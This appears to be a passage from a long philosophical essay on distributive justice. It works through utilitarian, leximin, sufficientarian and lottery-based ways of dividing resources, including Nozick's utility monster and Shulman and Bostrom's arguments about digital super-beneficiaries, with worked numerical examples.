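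If x units give the disabled person a benefit of √x and the pleasure-wizard 2√x, equal shares make the pleasure-wizard twice as well off. The utilitarian division gives the disabled person 20 units and the pleasure-wizard 80, which makes the pleasure-wizard four times as well off.

Sen limited his objection to people who are at a disadvantage in both total and marginal utility. A person with less utility at a given income doesn't necessarily gain less from extra income. If the disabled person would gain more from the next unit when incomes are equal, utilitarianism favours that person too.

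Many disabilities don't fit that description, because they make life more expensive without weakening its pleasures. Suppose someone must spend half of any income on care, and the curvature is 2. Capacity then multiplies resources, and the utilitarian controller gives this person 58.6 units out of 100.

If one person needs care that costs a fixed 20 units, and both people benefit equally from whatever remains, the best division of 100 units is 60/40. Each then has 40 units to live on, so the controller has fully compensated for the cost of care. Sen's objection is strongest in cases such as a long illness that dulls the enjoyment of everything money can buy.

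Other principles, such as leximin, would treat Sen's disabled person differently. Leximin, which Sen discusses, ranks outcomes by how well off the worst-off person is and settles ties by looking at the next worst-off. In the example, it gives the disabled person 80 units and the pleasure-wizard 20, so each has a utility of 8.9 and the total is 17.9. The uninformed controller reached the same division, which was a mistake in that case because the aim was to maximise the total.

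Rawls's difference principle also gives priority to the worst-off, but it judges who is worst-off by goods such as income, rights and opportunities. A disability that lowers a person's utility without lowering their income therefore doesn't change what that person gets. Sen quotes Rawls as saying that hard cases can "distract our moral perception", and replies that leaving such cases out may guarantee the opposite mistake.

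Utilitarians can deny treating the disabled person unfairly. Sen cites the philosopher Richard Hare, who claimed that giving equal weight to everyone's equal interests leads to utilitarianism. On this view, equal gains count the same whoever receives them, and the pleasure-wizard gets more units only because those units produce larger gains.

Sen answered that treating people's interests equally can mean either counting equal gains equally or trying to make people's lives go equally well. If everyone has the same benefit function, both lead to equal shares, and Sen described the equality that utilitarians reach as "the marginal tail wagging the total dog". When people's benefit functions differ, someone has to choose between the two approaches or combine them. Sen's objection doesn't require disadvantage to take priority over everything else, because giving it any weight at all is incompatible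 with maximising the sum of benefits alone.

### Pleasure machines and the utility monster

Friedman gave a more extreme form of the objection. He imagined that a new technique had identified a hundred people in the United States as vastly more efficient "pleasure machines" than anyone else. Maximising total utility would require giving each of them an income ten thousand times that of the next most efficient person. Friedman asked whether Lerner would accept that division as the best one, even if it had no bad effects on production. Friedman credited the argument to the economist Henry Simons, who had published a version in 1938.

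The capacity needed to justify such incomes depends heavily on the curvature, η. If capacity multiplies utility, the hundred need 100 times anyone else's capacity at η = 0.5, 10,000 times at η = 1 and 100 million times at η = 2. If it multiplies resources, they need 10,000 times anyone else's capacity at η = 0.5, and no capacity is large enough when η is 1 or more.

The hundred would also cost everyone else less than the example suggests. The United States had about 144 million people in 1947. If all the others had equal incomes, the hundred would together receive as much as a million of them, or about 0.7 per cent of the national income. The rest of the population would hardly notice the loss, so anyone who finds the division outrageous must object mainly to the size of the gap.

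*Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2020) quotes the philosopher Robert Nozick's 1974 description of a "utility monster", a being that always gains far more utility from other people's sacrifices than those people lose. If such a being existed, utilitarianism would seem to require that everyone be "sacrificed in the monster's maw". Nozick thought this was unacceptable and counted against the theory.

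Great capacity alone doesn't quite produce such a monster. With the benefit functions used here, marginal utility rises without limit as a share approaches zero, so the other recipient always gets something. If the monster has a million times the capacity, the other recipient gets 0.0001 of a unit at a curvature of 1 and 0.1 at a curvature of 2. The monster can take everything only if the other recipient's marginal utility stays finite as its share approaches zero. With a benefit function of ln(1 + x), for example, a monster with 101 times the capacity gets all 100 units.

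A recipient can also become a monster because its gains shrink less with each additional unit, even if it gains no more than others from the first. In the example with utilities of x and √x, both recipients get a utility of 1 from their first unit. The hundredth unit still adds 1 for the first recipient but only about 0.05 for the second. Total utility is highest when the first recipient gets 99.75 units and the second gets 0.25.

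Whether a recipient has greater capacity or a flatter curve matters more as the stock grows. If the recipients' utilities are √x and 2√x, the less able one gets a fifth of any stock, or 200,000 units out of a million. If the utilities are x and √x, the second recipient gets 0.25 units whether the stock is a hundred or a million.

Smaller differences in curvature have a milder effect. Suppose one recipient has a curvature of 0.5 and the other a curvature of 1, and their marginal utilities are equal when each has one unit. The second gets 10 units from a stock of 110 (9 per cent), but 1,000 units from a stock of about a million (0.1 per cent). A singleton with a very large stock may therefore give far more to a recipient whose benefits diminish slowly than to one whose pleasures are merely intense.

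### Digital minds as super-beneficiaries

Shulman and Bostrom argue that utility monsters may become real in the form of digital minds, which run on computer hardware. They assume that suitably designed digital minds could be conscious. They use "super-beneficiary" for any being that is superhumanly efficient at deriving well-being from resources, because they think the name "utility monster" is potentially offensive.

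*Sharing the World with Digital Minds* lists nine ways in which digital minds could outdo humans, one of which is that they could be copied quickly and cheaply. *Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)*, a post on the EA Forum, objects that this conflates the claims of one very efficient being with the combined claims of many. The objection is fair, because the paper's definition concerns individuals. Copying and the best size for a mind raise different problems from those of a single recipient, for whom the important question is how each feature changes the benefit function.

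**Subjective speed.** A digital mind with human-like abilities could probably think at least thousands of times faster than a human, given enough hardware. Shulman and Bostrom argue that it would live through thousands of years in one calendar year, and that this subjective time is the right measure of what it gains from a longer life. At low speeds, doubling the speed takes about twice as much hardware, so each added unit of resources provides about as much extra subjective time as the last. As the speed approaches the limits of technology, further increases take more resources.

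Speed therefore mainly slows the fall in benefit from each extra unit of resources. A human who already has food, shelter and medicine can't turn extra resources into another thousand years of life, but the digital mind can. This makes speed the most plausible way for one recipient to keep benefiting from a very large stock of resources. The benefit per unit holds steady only if the later years are as good for the mind as the earlier ones, and they may not be if it gets bored or runs out of worthwhile things to do.

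**Freedom from boredom.** Human pleasures wear off through boredom and tolerance, and hunger limits how much anyone can enjoy food. Shulman and Bostrom suggest that designers could loosen these limits in digital minds. Since boredom and tolerance are part of why human benefits diminish, this would also make benefits diminish more slowly as resources increase, and it would help with the problem of later years. A designer could instead make a mind cheerful whatever happens to it. That mind would have a very good life, but extra resources wouldn't improve it, so the controller would have no reason to give it a larger share.

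Engineered minds might also feel pleasures more intense than any human brain can produce. Shulman and Bostrom argue for this on evolutionary grounds. An animal can lose all its future offspring by staying in a fire for a few moments, but no single meal or sexual encounter can add nearly as many. Evolution may therefore have made the worst pains more intense than the best pleasures, and a designer could make pleasures that match those pains in intensity.

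If a mind needs resources to reach its most intense states, a wider range of intensity raises its capacity in the sense of multiplying the utility it gets from them. Its utility curve can keep the same shape as a human's, so at η = 1 a mind whose pleasures are ten times as intense gets ten times a human's share. But if a small, fixed amount of computing power is enough to keep the mind in perfect bliss, it needs no more than that.

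Shulman and Bostrom consider the possibility that the energy that keeps one human alive for a month could sustain ten digital minds for a year, which is 120 times as much life. If a single digital mind is 120 times as efficient as a human at turning resources into a given standard of living, the share it should get depends on η. When 100 units are divided between the two, the digital mind gets 99.2 at η = 0.5, 50 at η = 1, and only 8.4 at η = 2.

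**Easily satisfied preferences.** Some theories hold that well-being consists in getting what one wants. On such a theory, a digital mind could do very well if it wanted only something trivial, such as for a red button to be pressed at least once or for at least fourteen stars to exist. Some versions exclude unreasonable preferences, but Shulman and Bostrom think designers could also make more normal preferences, such as for company or achievement, very easy to satisfy in virtual reality.

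A mind that only wants a button pressed gains a lot from the first small amount of resources and nothing afterwards, so the controller should press the button and use the rest elsewhere. A mind that wants fourteen stars already has what it wants, so it needs only the resources that keep it running. Preferences that take few resources to satisfy give a mind a high average benefit per unit of resources, but they reduce its claim to a large share.

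Unusually strong preferences would instead raise a recipient's capacity to benefit, if anyone could compare the strength of different beings' preferences on a common scale. Theories that count achievement or friendship as good in themselves allow for returns that diminish more slowly as resources increase, since a digital mind might pursue ever more elaborate projects without losing motivation.

Shulman and Bostrom conclude that, once super-beneficiaries exist, a simple utilitarian view requires people to give them all resources, even if humanity dies out as a result, unless humans are still useful for something. If there is only one super-beneficiary, this doesn't follow from the definition of "super-beneficiary", which concerns how much well-being a being gets per unit of resources. The controller should take a human's last units only if the super-beneficiary, after everything it has already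 received, would still gain more from them than the human would. Fast minds that never tire of life might meet that condition, but minds that merely need few resources to run or are easy to please might not.

They also argue that rejecting utilitarianism doesn't remove the problem. Even if a moral view forbids taking people's possessions to give them to whoever would benefit most, super-beneficiaries could still have stronger claims to state aid or natural resources, which would leave less for humans. They could also have stronger claims to the controller's unclaimed stock.

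### Replies to the utility monster

Shulman and Bostrom cite a reply to Nozick from the philosopher Derek Parfit, who argued in 1984 that people struggle to picture a life with millions of times the value of even the best human one. A reader who tries to imagine Nozick's monster may instead picture a greedy human whose pleasures are much like anyone else's. Refusing to sacrifice people for that human would be correct on utilitarian grounds too, so the refusal is weak evidence against utilitarianism.

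This reply helps utilitarians only a little. Parfit himself thought that similar results follow from very large populations, which are easier to imagine. A single recipient also needs much less than a million times the other's capacity. If the curvature is 0.5, ten times is enough to leave the other with one unit out of 100. We can also at least partly imagine a mind that lives a thousand good years in the time a human lives one, because each of its years could resemble a good human year.

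Another reply is that people object to feeding the monster for reasons other than its larger gains. The word "monster" suggests a predator, and being sacrificed suggests being robbed or killed. People may also distrust any claim to superior capacity, with good reason, since Edgeworth's hierarchy of classes shows how easily such a claim can flatter those who already have more. Or they may feel that a being with so much must have had enough by now. That would be true of a human, but the monster by definition still gains enormously from every further unit.

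We can separate these influences by changing the example. Suppose nobody owns the 100 units and the abler recipient is in agony. It would use 80 units for a drug that relieves the pain, while the other recipient would use them for small comforts. Many people would accept an 80/20 split here, even though the gains and losses could be the same as in a small-scale version of Nozick's case. They don't seem to object to concentration itself.

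Suppose the abler recipient already has a wonderful life and would use the 80 units to make it even better. If the same people now object, they are probably responding to how well off the recipients are. That is a real disagreement with the utilitarian rule, and the priority view rests on it.

Neither reply helps much with Sen's disabled person. It is easy to imagine one person getting twice as much out of their income as another, and the example involves no predator or theft. Someone who accepts the utilitarian rule still has to give the disabled person the smaller share whenever that person gains less from each extra unit of income.

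## Thresholds, increasing returns and the number of recipients

The arguments for equal shares, and for larger shares for abler recipients, assume concave benefit functions. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt attacked that premise in a 1987 essay, *Equality as a Moral Ideal*. In his example, ten people need five units each to survive, and there are only 40 units. Equal shares would give everyone four units and all ten would die, but giving five units each to eight people would save those eight. Frankfurt thought insisting on equality here would be "morally grotesque". *Is Harry Frankfurt's “Doctrine of Sufficiency” Sufficient?* (Chung, 2016) examines the example closely.

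The benefit function in this case is a step function. The first four units do nothing for a person, and the fifth saves their life. If everyone starts with four units, moving one unit from one person to another saves the second and leaves the first no worse off, since they would have died anyway. Under a concave function, the same transfer would lower the total benefit.

The example also depends on scarcity. With 50 units, equal shares would save everyone.

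### Whether marginal utility has to fall

Frankfurt revised the essay in 2015 as *Economic Equality as a Moral Ideal*. He argues against Abba Lerner's case for equal incomes, denying both that people benefit alike from money and that the marginal utility of money must fall. He says that people tire of particular goods because repetition dulls the senses, but that money can buy anything. Someone bored with one pleasure can spend the next dollar on another, or return to an old one after a rest.

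Lerner argued that marginal utility must fall for anyone who spends sensibly, because they buy the most satisfying things first and spend extra income on things that seemed less worthwhile. This argument works if everything comes in small, cheap units. But a person with little money may have passed over something because it cost too much, even though it would have given them more satisfaction than anything they bought.

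Frankfurt describes someone who could spend their spare money on slightly better meat every night or save it for a ticket to an exciting ball game. The last dollar needed for the ticket can add more utility than all the dollars saved before it. Other goods need a period of "warming up". Chung mentions classical music and art-house films, which people often enjoy more once they know them well.

Thresholds of this kind can make marginal utility rise, but they matter less for large differences in wealth than for small ones. Suppose a ticket costs $40. Someone who can save $10 a week buys one every four weeks, and someone who can save $20 buys one every two. The benefit function for a single week has a step in it, but the function for a whole year is nearly a straight line. If the controller can't tell how much each person has saved, giving either of them an extra dollar has about a one in forty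 chance of bringing their savings up to the price of a ticket. Marginal utility can still be lower for people who already go to every game than for people who rarely see one.

Frankfurt also argues that redistribution causes inflation. Giving money to the poor raises demand without raising supply, so prices rise and people in the middle can afford less, which offsets what the poor gain. But if marginal utility does fall and people benefit alike, goods that pass from the middle to the poor do more good there, so the offset is only partial. A controller that hands out food or computer hardware instead of money avoids the problem.

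How often marginal utility rises in practice is an empirical question. A reply to Frankfurt in course notes from Pomona College points out that economists infer falling marginal utility from behaviour, such as buying insurance. This assumes that people's attitudes to risk reveal how much they benefit from money. By the same reasoning, buying lottery tickets would be evidence of rising marginal utility. Karelis (2008), in *Distributive Justice and the Public Good*, rejects the general claim that marginal utility falls, which he traces to the eighteenth-century mathematician Daniel Bernoulli.

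The legal scholar Sarah Lawsky, in *On the Edge*, finds some evidence for falling marginal utility, but also some suggesting that a significant number of people have rising marginal utility over part of the range of wealth. If so, maximising total well-being would sometimes require taking from poorer people to give to certain richer ones. Lawsky suggests that someone who finds this unpalatable could value equality directly. They could also keep the assumption of falling marginal utility but admit that it is a judgment about how much the rich *should* value another dollar.

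### Corn to eat and corn to plant

Thomas Nagel suggested that egalitarians and utilitarians agree in practice, whatever their differences in theory, because marginal utility falls. The philosopher David Schmidtz (2012) replies in *On the Utility of Equal Shares*, a chapter of a book first published in 2006, that this argument for equal shares does not work.

The Mises Review's *The Myth of Redistributive Justice* (2006), a largely favourable review from a libertarian publisher, describes Schmidtz's example. Joe Rich has two units of corn. He eats one and, having no better use for the other, plants it. A poor person would eat the second unit, so giving it to them relieves hunger now but leaves less seed in the ground. Schmidtz recognises that the usual argument assumes a fixed stock, and argues that dropping this assumption may remove the egalitarian conclusion entirely rather than just weaken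 it. Depending on who starts with what and how production works, falling marginal utility can count against redistribution.

Peter Singer, replying to Schmidtz in Cato Unbound's *Why Care About Equality* (2006), treats incentives and diminishing marginal utility as opposing considerations. Incentives may justify letting talented people become rich, but Joe Rich would not notice losing $1,000, and Jane Poor would gain a great deal from receiving it.

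The corn example combines the question of how much to plant with the question of who should eat. Suppose each person's benefit in a year is √x, where x is the number of units they eat, Jane starts with nothing, and a planted unit yields two units next year. If Joe and Jane each eat a unit now, their total benefit over the two years is 2. If Joe eats one unit, plants the other and keeps the harvest, the total is 2.41. If the controller plants one unit and divides both the other unit and the harvest equally, the total is 3.41. Planting is therefore better than eating everything at once, but the example gives no reason for Joe to own the harvest. Schmidtz's objection is strongest when private owners would grow more than the controller could, or would stop planting if they had to share.

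### How many to serve

Most thresholds are less abrupt than Frankfurt's. A little of a medicine may do almost nothing, a full course may do most of the possible good, and a double course may add little more. The benefit function is then S-shaped: convex for small shares and concave for large ones. One example is

b(x) = x² / (x² + 100).

Marginal utility rises until a recipient has about 5.8 units and falls after that. To decide how many recipients to serve, the controller needs the average benefit per unit,

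b(x)/x = x / (x² + 100),

which is greatest at x = 10, where each unit produces 0.05 on average. Since no share of any size can do better than that, 40 units can't produce a total above 2.0. Giving ten units to each of four people reaches that limit. If all ten people get four units, the total is only 1.38.

Under scarcity, then, the controller should give as many recipients as possible the share with the highest average benefit. In Frankfurt's case that share is five units, so 40 units are enough for eight people.

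| Stock for ten people | Total from equal shares | Best division | Best total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 1.38 | 4 people get 10 each | 2.00 |
| 70 | 3.29 | 7 people get 10 each | 3.50 |
| 100 | 5.00 | 10 people get 10 each | 5.00 |
| 200 | 8.00 | 10 people get 20 each | 8.00 |

With 100 units or more, everyone can get at least ten units, the share with the highest average return. The curve is concave from there on, so equal shares are best again. When the stock doesn't divide evenly into tens, the best share can be slightly more or less than ten. With 45 units, for example, five shares of nine are slightly better than four of 11.25.

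Giving everything to one person is best only if marginal utility keeps rising, or starts to fall too late to change the result. An initial rise isn't enough. All 40 units would produce a benefit of only 0.94 for a single recipient, which is less than the total from equal shares.

When the curve is S-shaped, a controller that tries only small changes can also miss a better division, because the total can fall before it rises. With 80 units and ten people, equal shares of eight give a total of 3.90, and moving one unit from one person to another lowers it. But taking everything from two people and giving ten units to each of the others raises the total to 4.00.

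### Survival and contentment

Frankfurt drew a different lesson from his example. He held that what matters morally is whether people have enough, and he wanted scarce resources distributed so that as many people as possible have enough. Chung objects that this rule doesn't save eight people. By "enough" Frankfurt meant enough to be reasonably content, and he said that someone who barely gets by does not have enough.

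Chung therefore gives each of the ten people two thresholds. Everyone needs five units to survive, but to be content they need 6, 6, 6, 7, 7, 8, 9, 10, 11 and 12 units respectively. The 40 units can make the first six people content, but the other four then die. Giving eight people five units each would save them but make nobody content, so by Frankfurt's standard it would achieve nothing.

For a utilitarian, the best choice depends on how much value contentment adds to survival. Suppose being alive counts as 1 and being content adds c. Saving eight people then scores 8. Saving seven and making four of them content scores 7 + 4c, and saving six and making them all content scores 6 + 6c. The controller should save eight if c is below a quarter, seven if c is between a quarter and a half, and six if c is above a half. Chung's objection is therefore convincing if contentment adds little compared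 with staying alive.

Chung takes a repair to Frankfurt's rule from the philosopher Robert Huseby. The revised rule recognises both thresholds and gives priority to people below the lower one, but this can waste resources. Suppose one person has the seven units needed for contentment, another has nothing, and one unit is left over. The revised rule gives that unit to the second person, who dies anyway. Frankfurt avoided this mistake by arguing that if there were 41 units in his example, the spare one need not go to someone it couldn't save. The smooth curve gives a similar answer, because an extra unit adds about 0.05 for someone with ten units and only 0.01 for someone with none.

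Chung also considers adding an exception for any principle that nobody could reasonably reject, such as not causing more deaths than necessary. This would save eight people, but an egalitarian could add the same exception. Since the exception saves them in either case, the example doesn't support Frankfurt's view over the egalitarian one.

*On Harry Frankfurt's “Equality as a Moral Ideal”* (Mulligan 2015), a sympathetic retrospective, concentrates on Frankfurt's warning against comparing oneself with others. Mulligan imagines Sophie, who has exactly as much of something as she planned to have and is content until she learns that Bill has more. Bill may have given up more to get it, and his plans may need still more, so the comparison gives her no reason for resentment. If recipients accepted this, the controller would have one less reason to keep shares equal. The two people who get nothing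 in Frankfurt's case would still have a complaint, though, because they die, which is bad for them however much others have.

### Lotteries and turns

If ten identical people compete for four places, the total is the same whichever four the controller serves, so it can choose them by lottery. Each person then has a 40 per cent chance of a benefit of 0.5, which is an expected benefit of 0.2, compared with a certain 0.138 from an equal share. In Frankfurt's case, a lottery gives each person an 80 per cent chance of living, while equal shares give them no chance. People who care only about their own expected benefit would all choose the lottery over equal shares.

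Lotteries in effect remove the convex part of the curve. If the average share is less than ten units, the controller can give each person an equal chance at ten, for an expected benefit of 0.05 times the average share. Above ten, it can divide the stock equally. If recipients are identical and equal chances count as equal treatment, the controller can therefore treat everyone equally and still achieve the highest expected total. With small groups, the total may fall slightly short of this because the stock doesn't divide into exact shares.

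The economist Peter Diamond argued in 1967 that fair chances also matter in themselves. Suppose two people would benefit equally from an indivisible good, and the controller can either give it to the first person outright or toss a coin. If the two possible outcomes are equally good, the gift and the coin toss are equally good under a rule that values a gamble by the average value of its outcomes. Diamond thought the toss was better because it gives the second person a fair chance. He accepted the rule for an individual's own choices but thought society should also care about how it reaches an outcome.

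This view faces a problem after the coin toss. If the first person wins, giving them the good leaves both people with exactly what they would have had if the first person had been given it outright. A controller that values chances might then seem to have a reason to toss the coin again, and again after that. To justify stopping, it has to count the chance the loser has already had. Diamond's defenders can say this, but they must then accept that the value of an outcome depends partly on what might have happened instead.

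Giving recipients equal chances can also reduce the total benefit when their needs differ. Suppose ten units could save either one person who needs all ten or two people who need five each. Tossing a coin between the two options saves 1.5 people on average, while choosing the pair saves two. A controller that cares only about the total would choose the pair, but one that also values fairness has to decide how many more expected deaths to accept in exchange for equal chances.

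If the stock renews itself, people can take turns. Suppose 40 units arrive every week and four people get ten each. Over five weeks, each of the ten people can have two turns, for an average benefit of 0.2 a week, without depending on luck. If people can store what they receive, equal shares of four units work just as well, because each person can save for two and a half weeks and then use ten units at once.

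Neither method saves everyone in Frankfurt's case, since a person who misses the first turn dies before the second. Turns work best for things like holidays or time on a shared machine, where waiting does no lasting harm.

### Choosing the number of recipients

A singleton might also decide how many recipients will exist. Suppose each one's well-being is ln(x/s), where s is the share at which life is neutral, neither good nor bad for the one living it. With less than s, the recipient would be better off not existing. If the controller divides a stock R equally among N recipients, total well-being is

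N × ln(R / (Ns)).

This is greatest when ln(R/(Ns)) = 1, so each recipient gets about 2.7 times s. The table shows the result for 100 units when s is one unit.

| Recipients | Share each | Well-being each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 4.61 | 4.6 |
| 10 | 10 | 2.30 | 23.0 |
| 37 | 2.70 | 0.99 | 36.8 |
| 90 | 1.11 | 0.11 | 9.5 |
| 100 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

As with the S-shaped curve, the best share is the one with the highest average benefit per unit. Although the logarithm is concave everywhere, each new recipient needs one unit before life becomes worth living, which works like a threshold. Adding people beyond 37 lowers the total benefit because too much of the stock goes to bringing lives up to neutral.

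The best share per recipient is s × η^(1/(η−1)), where η is the curvature of the benefit function and s is the amount a recipient needs to reach neutral. This is 4s at η = 0.5 and 2s at η = 2. Greater curvature favours giving less to more recipients, because the benefit of extra resources falls faster as a share grows. If benefits are linear, so that a share of x yields x − s, one recipient should get everything, since each additional recipient would use up s units to reach neutral.

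The result also depends heavily on where the controller puts the neutral point. If s is half a unit instead of one, the best number of recipients doubles to about 74. Creating recipients may also use resources. If each one takes five units to create, the best share rises to about 6.1 units and the number of recipients falls to nine.

All these figures depend on the assumption that the controller should maximise total well-being. If it maximised the average instead, it would create only one recipient and give that recipient all 100 units, for a total well-being of 4.6.

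### Many small minds or a few large ones

A controller that can design minds can choose their size as well as their number. Shulman and Bostrom consider a range from insect-like or even thermostat-like minds to superintelligent ones with more computing power than the whole human population. Larger minds need more resources, and may also be capable of more welfare. If welfare grows more slowly than resource use, vast numbers of tiny minds produce the most welfare, while a few giant minds do if it grows faster.

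Suppose a mind that requires c units of resources has a welfare of c^k. A stock of R units can support R/c such minds, with a total welfare of R × c^(k−1). With 100 units and k = 0.5, a hundred one-unit minds have a total welfare of 100, while one 100-unit mind has a welfare of 10. With k = 2, the hundred small minds still have a total of 100, but the large one has 10,000.

Shulman and Bostrom think it would be a suspicious coincidence if human-sized minds were best. That would need a threshold or a kink in the curve near the human scale, though they allow that there might be one if the concept of well-being is rooted in human experience. Even if human size were best, a different structure might be better. Much of the cortex processes detailed visual information, yet blind people seem to be just as aware as anyone else.

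If welfare grows more slowly than the resources a mind uses, they note, insects may already have a greater total capacity for welfare than humans. But nobody knows the value of k, or whether one value applies across the whole range. The smallest systems might have no welfare at all, in which case the curve would have a threshold and the best size for a mind would be somewhere above it. When k is close to 1, choosing the wrong size also matters less than the opposite conclusions suggest. At k = 0.9 or k = 1.1, the wrong choice between minds whose resource use differs by a factor of a million reduces total welfare only about fourfold.

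### When recipients can copy themselves

Recipients may increase their own numbers after the controller has decided how to divide the stock. Shulman and Bostrom point out that digital minds could copy themselves as fast as hardware became available. An equal basic income would then shrink as the number of minds rose, and could fall below what a human needs to live while still being enough for a digital mind.

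For example, suppose 100 humans share an annual income of 1,000 units equally. Each gets ten and needs five to survive. A digital mind that needs only 0.01 units a year then joins them, and the number of digital minds doubles every month. After seven months there are 128 digital minds, and an equal share is too small for a human to survive on. The digital minds could keep multiplying until the total population approached 100,000.

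Dividing the income so that everyone gains equally from each unit wouldn't protect the humans either. Shulman and Bostrom say this division would send the money to minds with low living costs, since the same payment might give a digital mind another year of life but a human only another day.

David Mathers, in *Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)*, replies that treating people equally doesn't require paying them equally. Many countries give disabled people benefits that others don't get, and few people consider this unfair. Likewise, if humans need more to survive, the state may give them more. Mathers misstates the original worry by saying that digital minds would cost more to support, but his reply fits the original worry better than it fits his version.

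But payments based on need would only delay the problem. In the example, the 100 humans would need 500 units, leaving enough for 50,000 digital minds. The digital population would pass that number in the sixteenth month. A controller whose only goal was to keep as many minds alive as possible would then stop supporting humans, because one human's five units could support 500 digital minds.

Mathers objects that Shulman and Bostrom conflate individual and collective claims, and his objection applies to groups as well as to single minds. He argues that digital minds would have more well-being in total because of their large numbers, but that this does not show they are more efficient as a group.

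The claim about groups needs qualifying, because a larger group can get more total benefit from the same stock. If each member gets a benefit of √x from x units, 100 units produce a total benefit of 20 in a group of four and 100 in a group of a hundred, since each member's share stays on the steep part of the curve. This advantage ends once shares fall below the size that gives the most benefit per unit, such as 2.7s in the logarithmic example. Copying that takes few resources can therefore make a group more efficient even if no member is, but unlimited copying eventually makes the group less efficient.

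### Whether there is a duty to create recipients

The case for creating more recipients assumes that a new happy life makes the outcome better. On strict person-affecting views it does not, because we have duties only to people who already exist. Shulman and Bostrom quote the philosopher Jan Narveson's slogan that "morality is about making people happy, not making happy people". If these views are right, the controller has no duty to create super-beneficiaries, and may even have a duty not to if they would take resources from existing people.

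In the logarithmic example, suppose ten people already share the 100 units. Creating another 27 would raise total well-being from 23.0 to 36.8, but the well-being of each of the original ten would fall from 2.3 to 1.0. On a strict person-affecting view, those losses count, and the newcomers' gains are no reason to create them. Existing minds could still gain a lot under this view. Shulman and Bostrom note that running a digital mind faster benefits an existing mind, so the controller has a reason to do it that doesn't apply to creating a copy.

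They object that strict views also leave people with no reason to protect future generations from climate change. Mathers replies that this objection confuses two claims. Someone can hold that creating happy people is neutral without holding that an act can be good only if it makes some particular person better off. Climate change might show that the second claim is false, but the first could still be true.

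On some views, creating good lives is morally neutral but creating bad ones is not. These asymmetric views imply that the controller has no duty to create happy digital minds but a strong duty to avoid creating miserable ones, even if that means large losses for existing people.

However, the person-affecting reply no longer applies to new recipients once they exist, because their interests then count too. Anyone who can make copies can therefore create new claims on the controller's stock. A controller that wants to limit those claims needs rules about copying before any copying begins.

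Shulman and Bostrom defend such rules by imagining that humans could produce a baby every few minutes by pouring garden debris into a biochemical reactor. Societies would probably limit reproduction, perhaps by issuing permits or requiring parents to post a bond to cover the child's needs. If people could duplicate themselves, a person might also have to share one vote with all their copies. If basic income followed the same rule, copies would share their original's payment, and the 100 humans would keep almost all of their ten units each, however many times the digital mind copied itself. But a thousand copies would have only about 0.01 units each, barely enough to keep running, and none of them would have chosen to exist.

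## What "diminishing" means on different measures of utility

In the examples so far, the controller knew each recipient's benefit function. In practice, someone would have to find out whether a recipient's utility from x units is √x, x or x², and the answer depends on how utility is measured. The measure could be based on how a recipient ranks different shares, how it chooses between gambles, how happy it is, or how much it has of things like knowledge, which might make a life better whether or not anyone enjoys them. Marginal utility can fall on one of these measures and stay level on another.

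### Rankings have no curve

Many economists use "utility" to mean ordinal utility, a number that shows only which of two options someone prefers. If a recipient prefers more units to fewer, √x, x and x² are all correct ordinal utilities for a share of x units, because they all rank larger shares higher. But each further unit adds less under √x, the same amount under x, and more under x², so whether marginal utility falls has no answer on this measure.

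A similar-sounding claim does make sense for rankings. Someone with ten loaves and one egg might swap three loaves for another egg, while someone with two loaves and six eggs might refuse to give up even one loaf. Economists can observe this pattern in what people trade. But it concerns how people exchange one good for another, and doesn't show that a second basket of loaves and eggs adds less to a life than the first.

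In the 1930s, economists such as Nicholas Kaldor and John Hicks tried to do welfare economics without comparing one person's utility with another's. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Economics and Economic Justice* explains that this left them with the Pareto principle, which in its usual form counts a change as an improvement if it benefits someone and harms nobody. The controller can't use this principle to choose between divisions of 100 units, because any move from one division to another takes units from a recipient.

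In 1939, Kaldor proposed a weaker test, which counts a change as an improvement if those who gain could compensate those who lose and still be better off. But a recipient who gains 30 units at the other's expense could compensate the other only by handing back all 30, which would leave no gain. So if the controller knows only how each recipient ranks the outcomes, it has no more reason to choose 50/50 than 100/0.

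### A scale built from gambles

In 1944, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed how to get more than a ranking of shares by asking people to rank gambles as well. For a recipient that can hold up to 100 units, the method works like this:

1. Set the utility of nothing at 0 and the utility of 100 units at 1.
2. Find the certain share that the recipient considers exactly as good as a coin toss between nothing and 100 units. If that share is 25 units, give it a utility of 0.5.
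3. Repeat with coin tosses between shares that already have a number. If 6.25 units are as good as a toss between nothing and 25, they get 0.25. If 56.25 units are as good as a toss between 25 and 100, they get 0.75.

These numbers are √x divided by ten. The method requires the recipient's ranking of gambles to obey the axioms of expected utility theory. Under one of these axioms, a recipient that prefers one gamble to another keeps that preference when the same third gamble is mixed into both in the same proportion. If the axioms hold, there is a scale on which the recipient always ranks gambles by their average utility.

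Only the zero point and the size of the unit are arbitrary on this scale, as they are in Celsius and Fahrenheit. If the controller squared the numbers, 25 units would have a utility of 0.25, and the average would no longer match the recipient's view of the first coin toss.

"Diminishing" now has a definite meaning, because the step from nothing to 25 units is as large on this scale as the step from 25 to 100. But the curve describes caution about gambles. A recipient with a concave scale prefers a certain 50 units to a coin toss between nothing and 100. This may be because the second 50 units would benefit it less than the first 50, or every unit might benefit it equally and it might dislike risking its well-being. Its choices, such as buying insurance, would be the same in both cases, so they can't show which explanation is right.

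Suppose two identical recipients each gain 1 unit of well-being from every unit of resources, but rank gambles by the average of ln x, where x is the amount of resources they receive. Each would accept a certain 40 units instead of a coin toss between 80 and 20, giving up 10 units of expected well-being to avoid the risk. If the controller adds up well-being, every division of a fixed total is equally good, but if it adds up the values of ln x, equal division is best.

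| Division of 100 units | Sum of gamble utilities (ln x) | Sum of well-being (x) |
|---|---|---|
| 50/50 | 7.82 | 100 |
| 60/40 | 7.78 | 100 |
| 80/20 | 7.38 | 100 |
| 99/1 | 4.60 | 100 |

Equal division is the only best option if we add the recipients' gamble utilities, but all divisions are equally good if we add their well-being. Since each recipient gets its share for certain, anyone who uses gamble utilities to choose a division must explain why the recipients' attitudes to gambles are relevant.

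Estimates of η from real choices between gambles also vary widely, from 0 to 10 or higher, according to Layard, Mayraz and Nickell (2007) in *The Marginal Utility of Income*. Game show contestants behaved almost as if η were 0, while a study of insurance purchases put it above 10. Explaining why shares have paid so much more than safe assets would require a value of 30 or more. At η = 10, doubling someone's income would cut their marginal utility to about a thousandth of what it was. It is hard to believe that the benefit of money falls that fast for people buying insurance and hardly at all for game show contestants. Either these choices reflect other things, such as fear or the fun of playing, or the models that turn them into estimates are wrong.

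### Harsanyi's theorem

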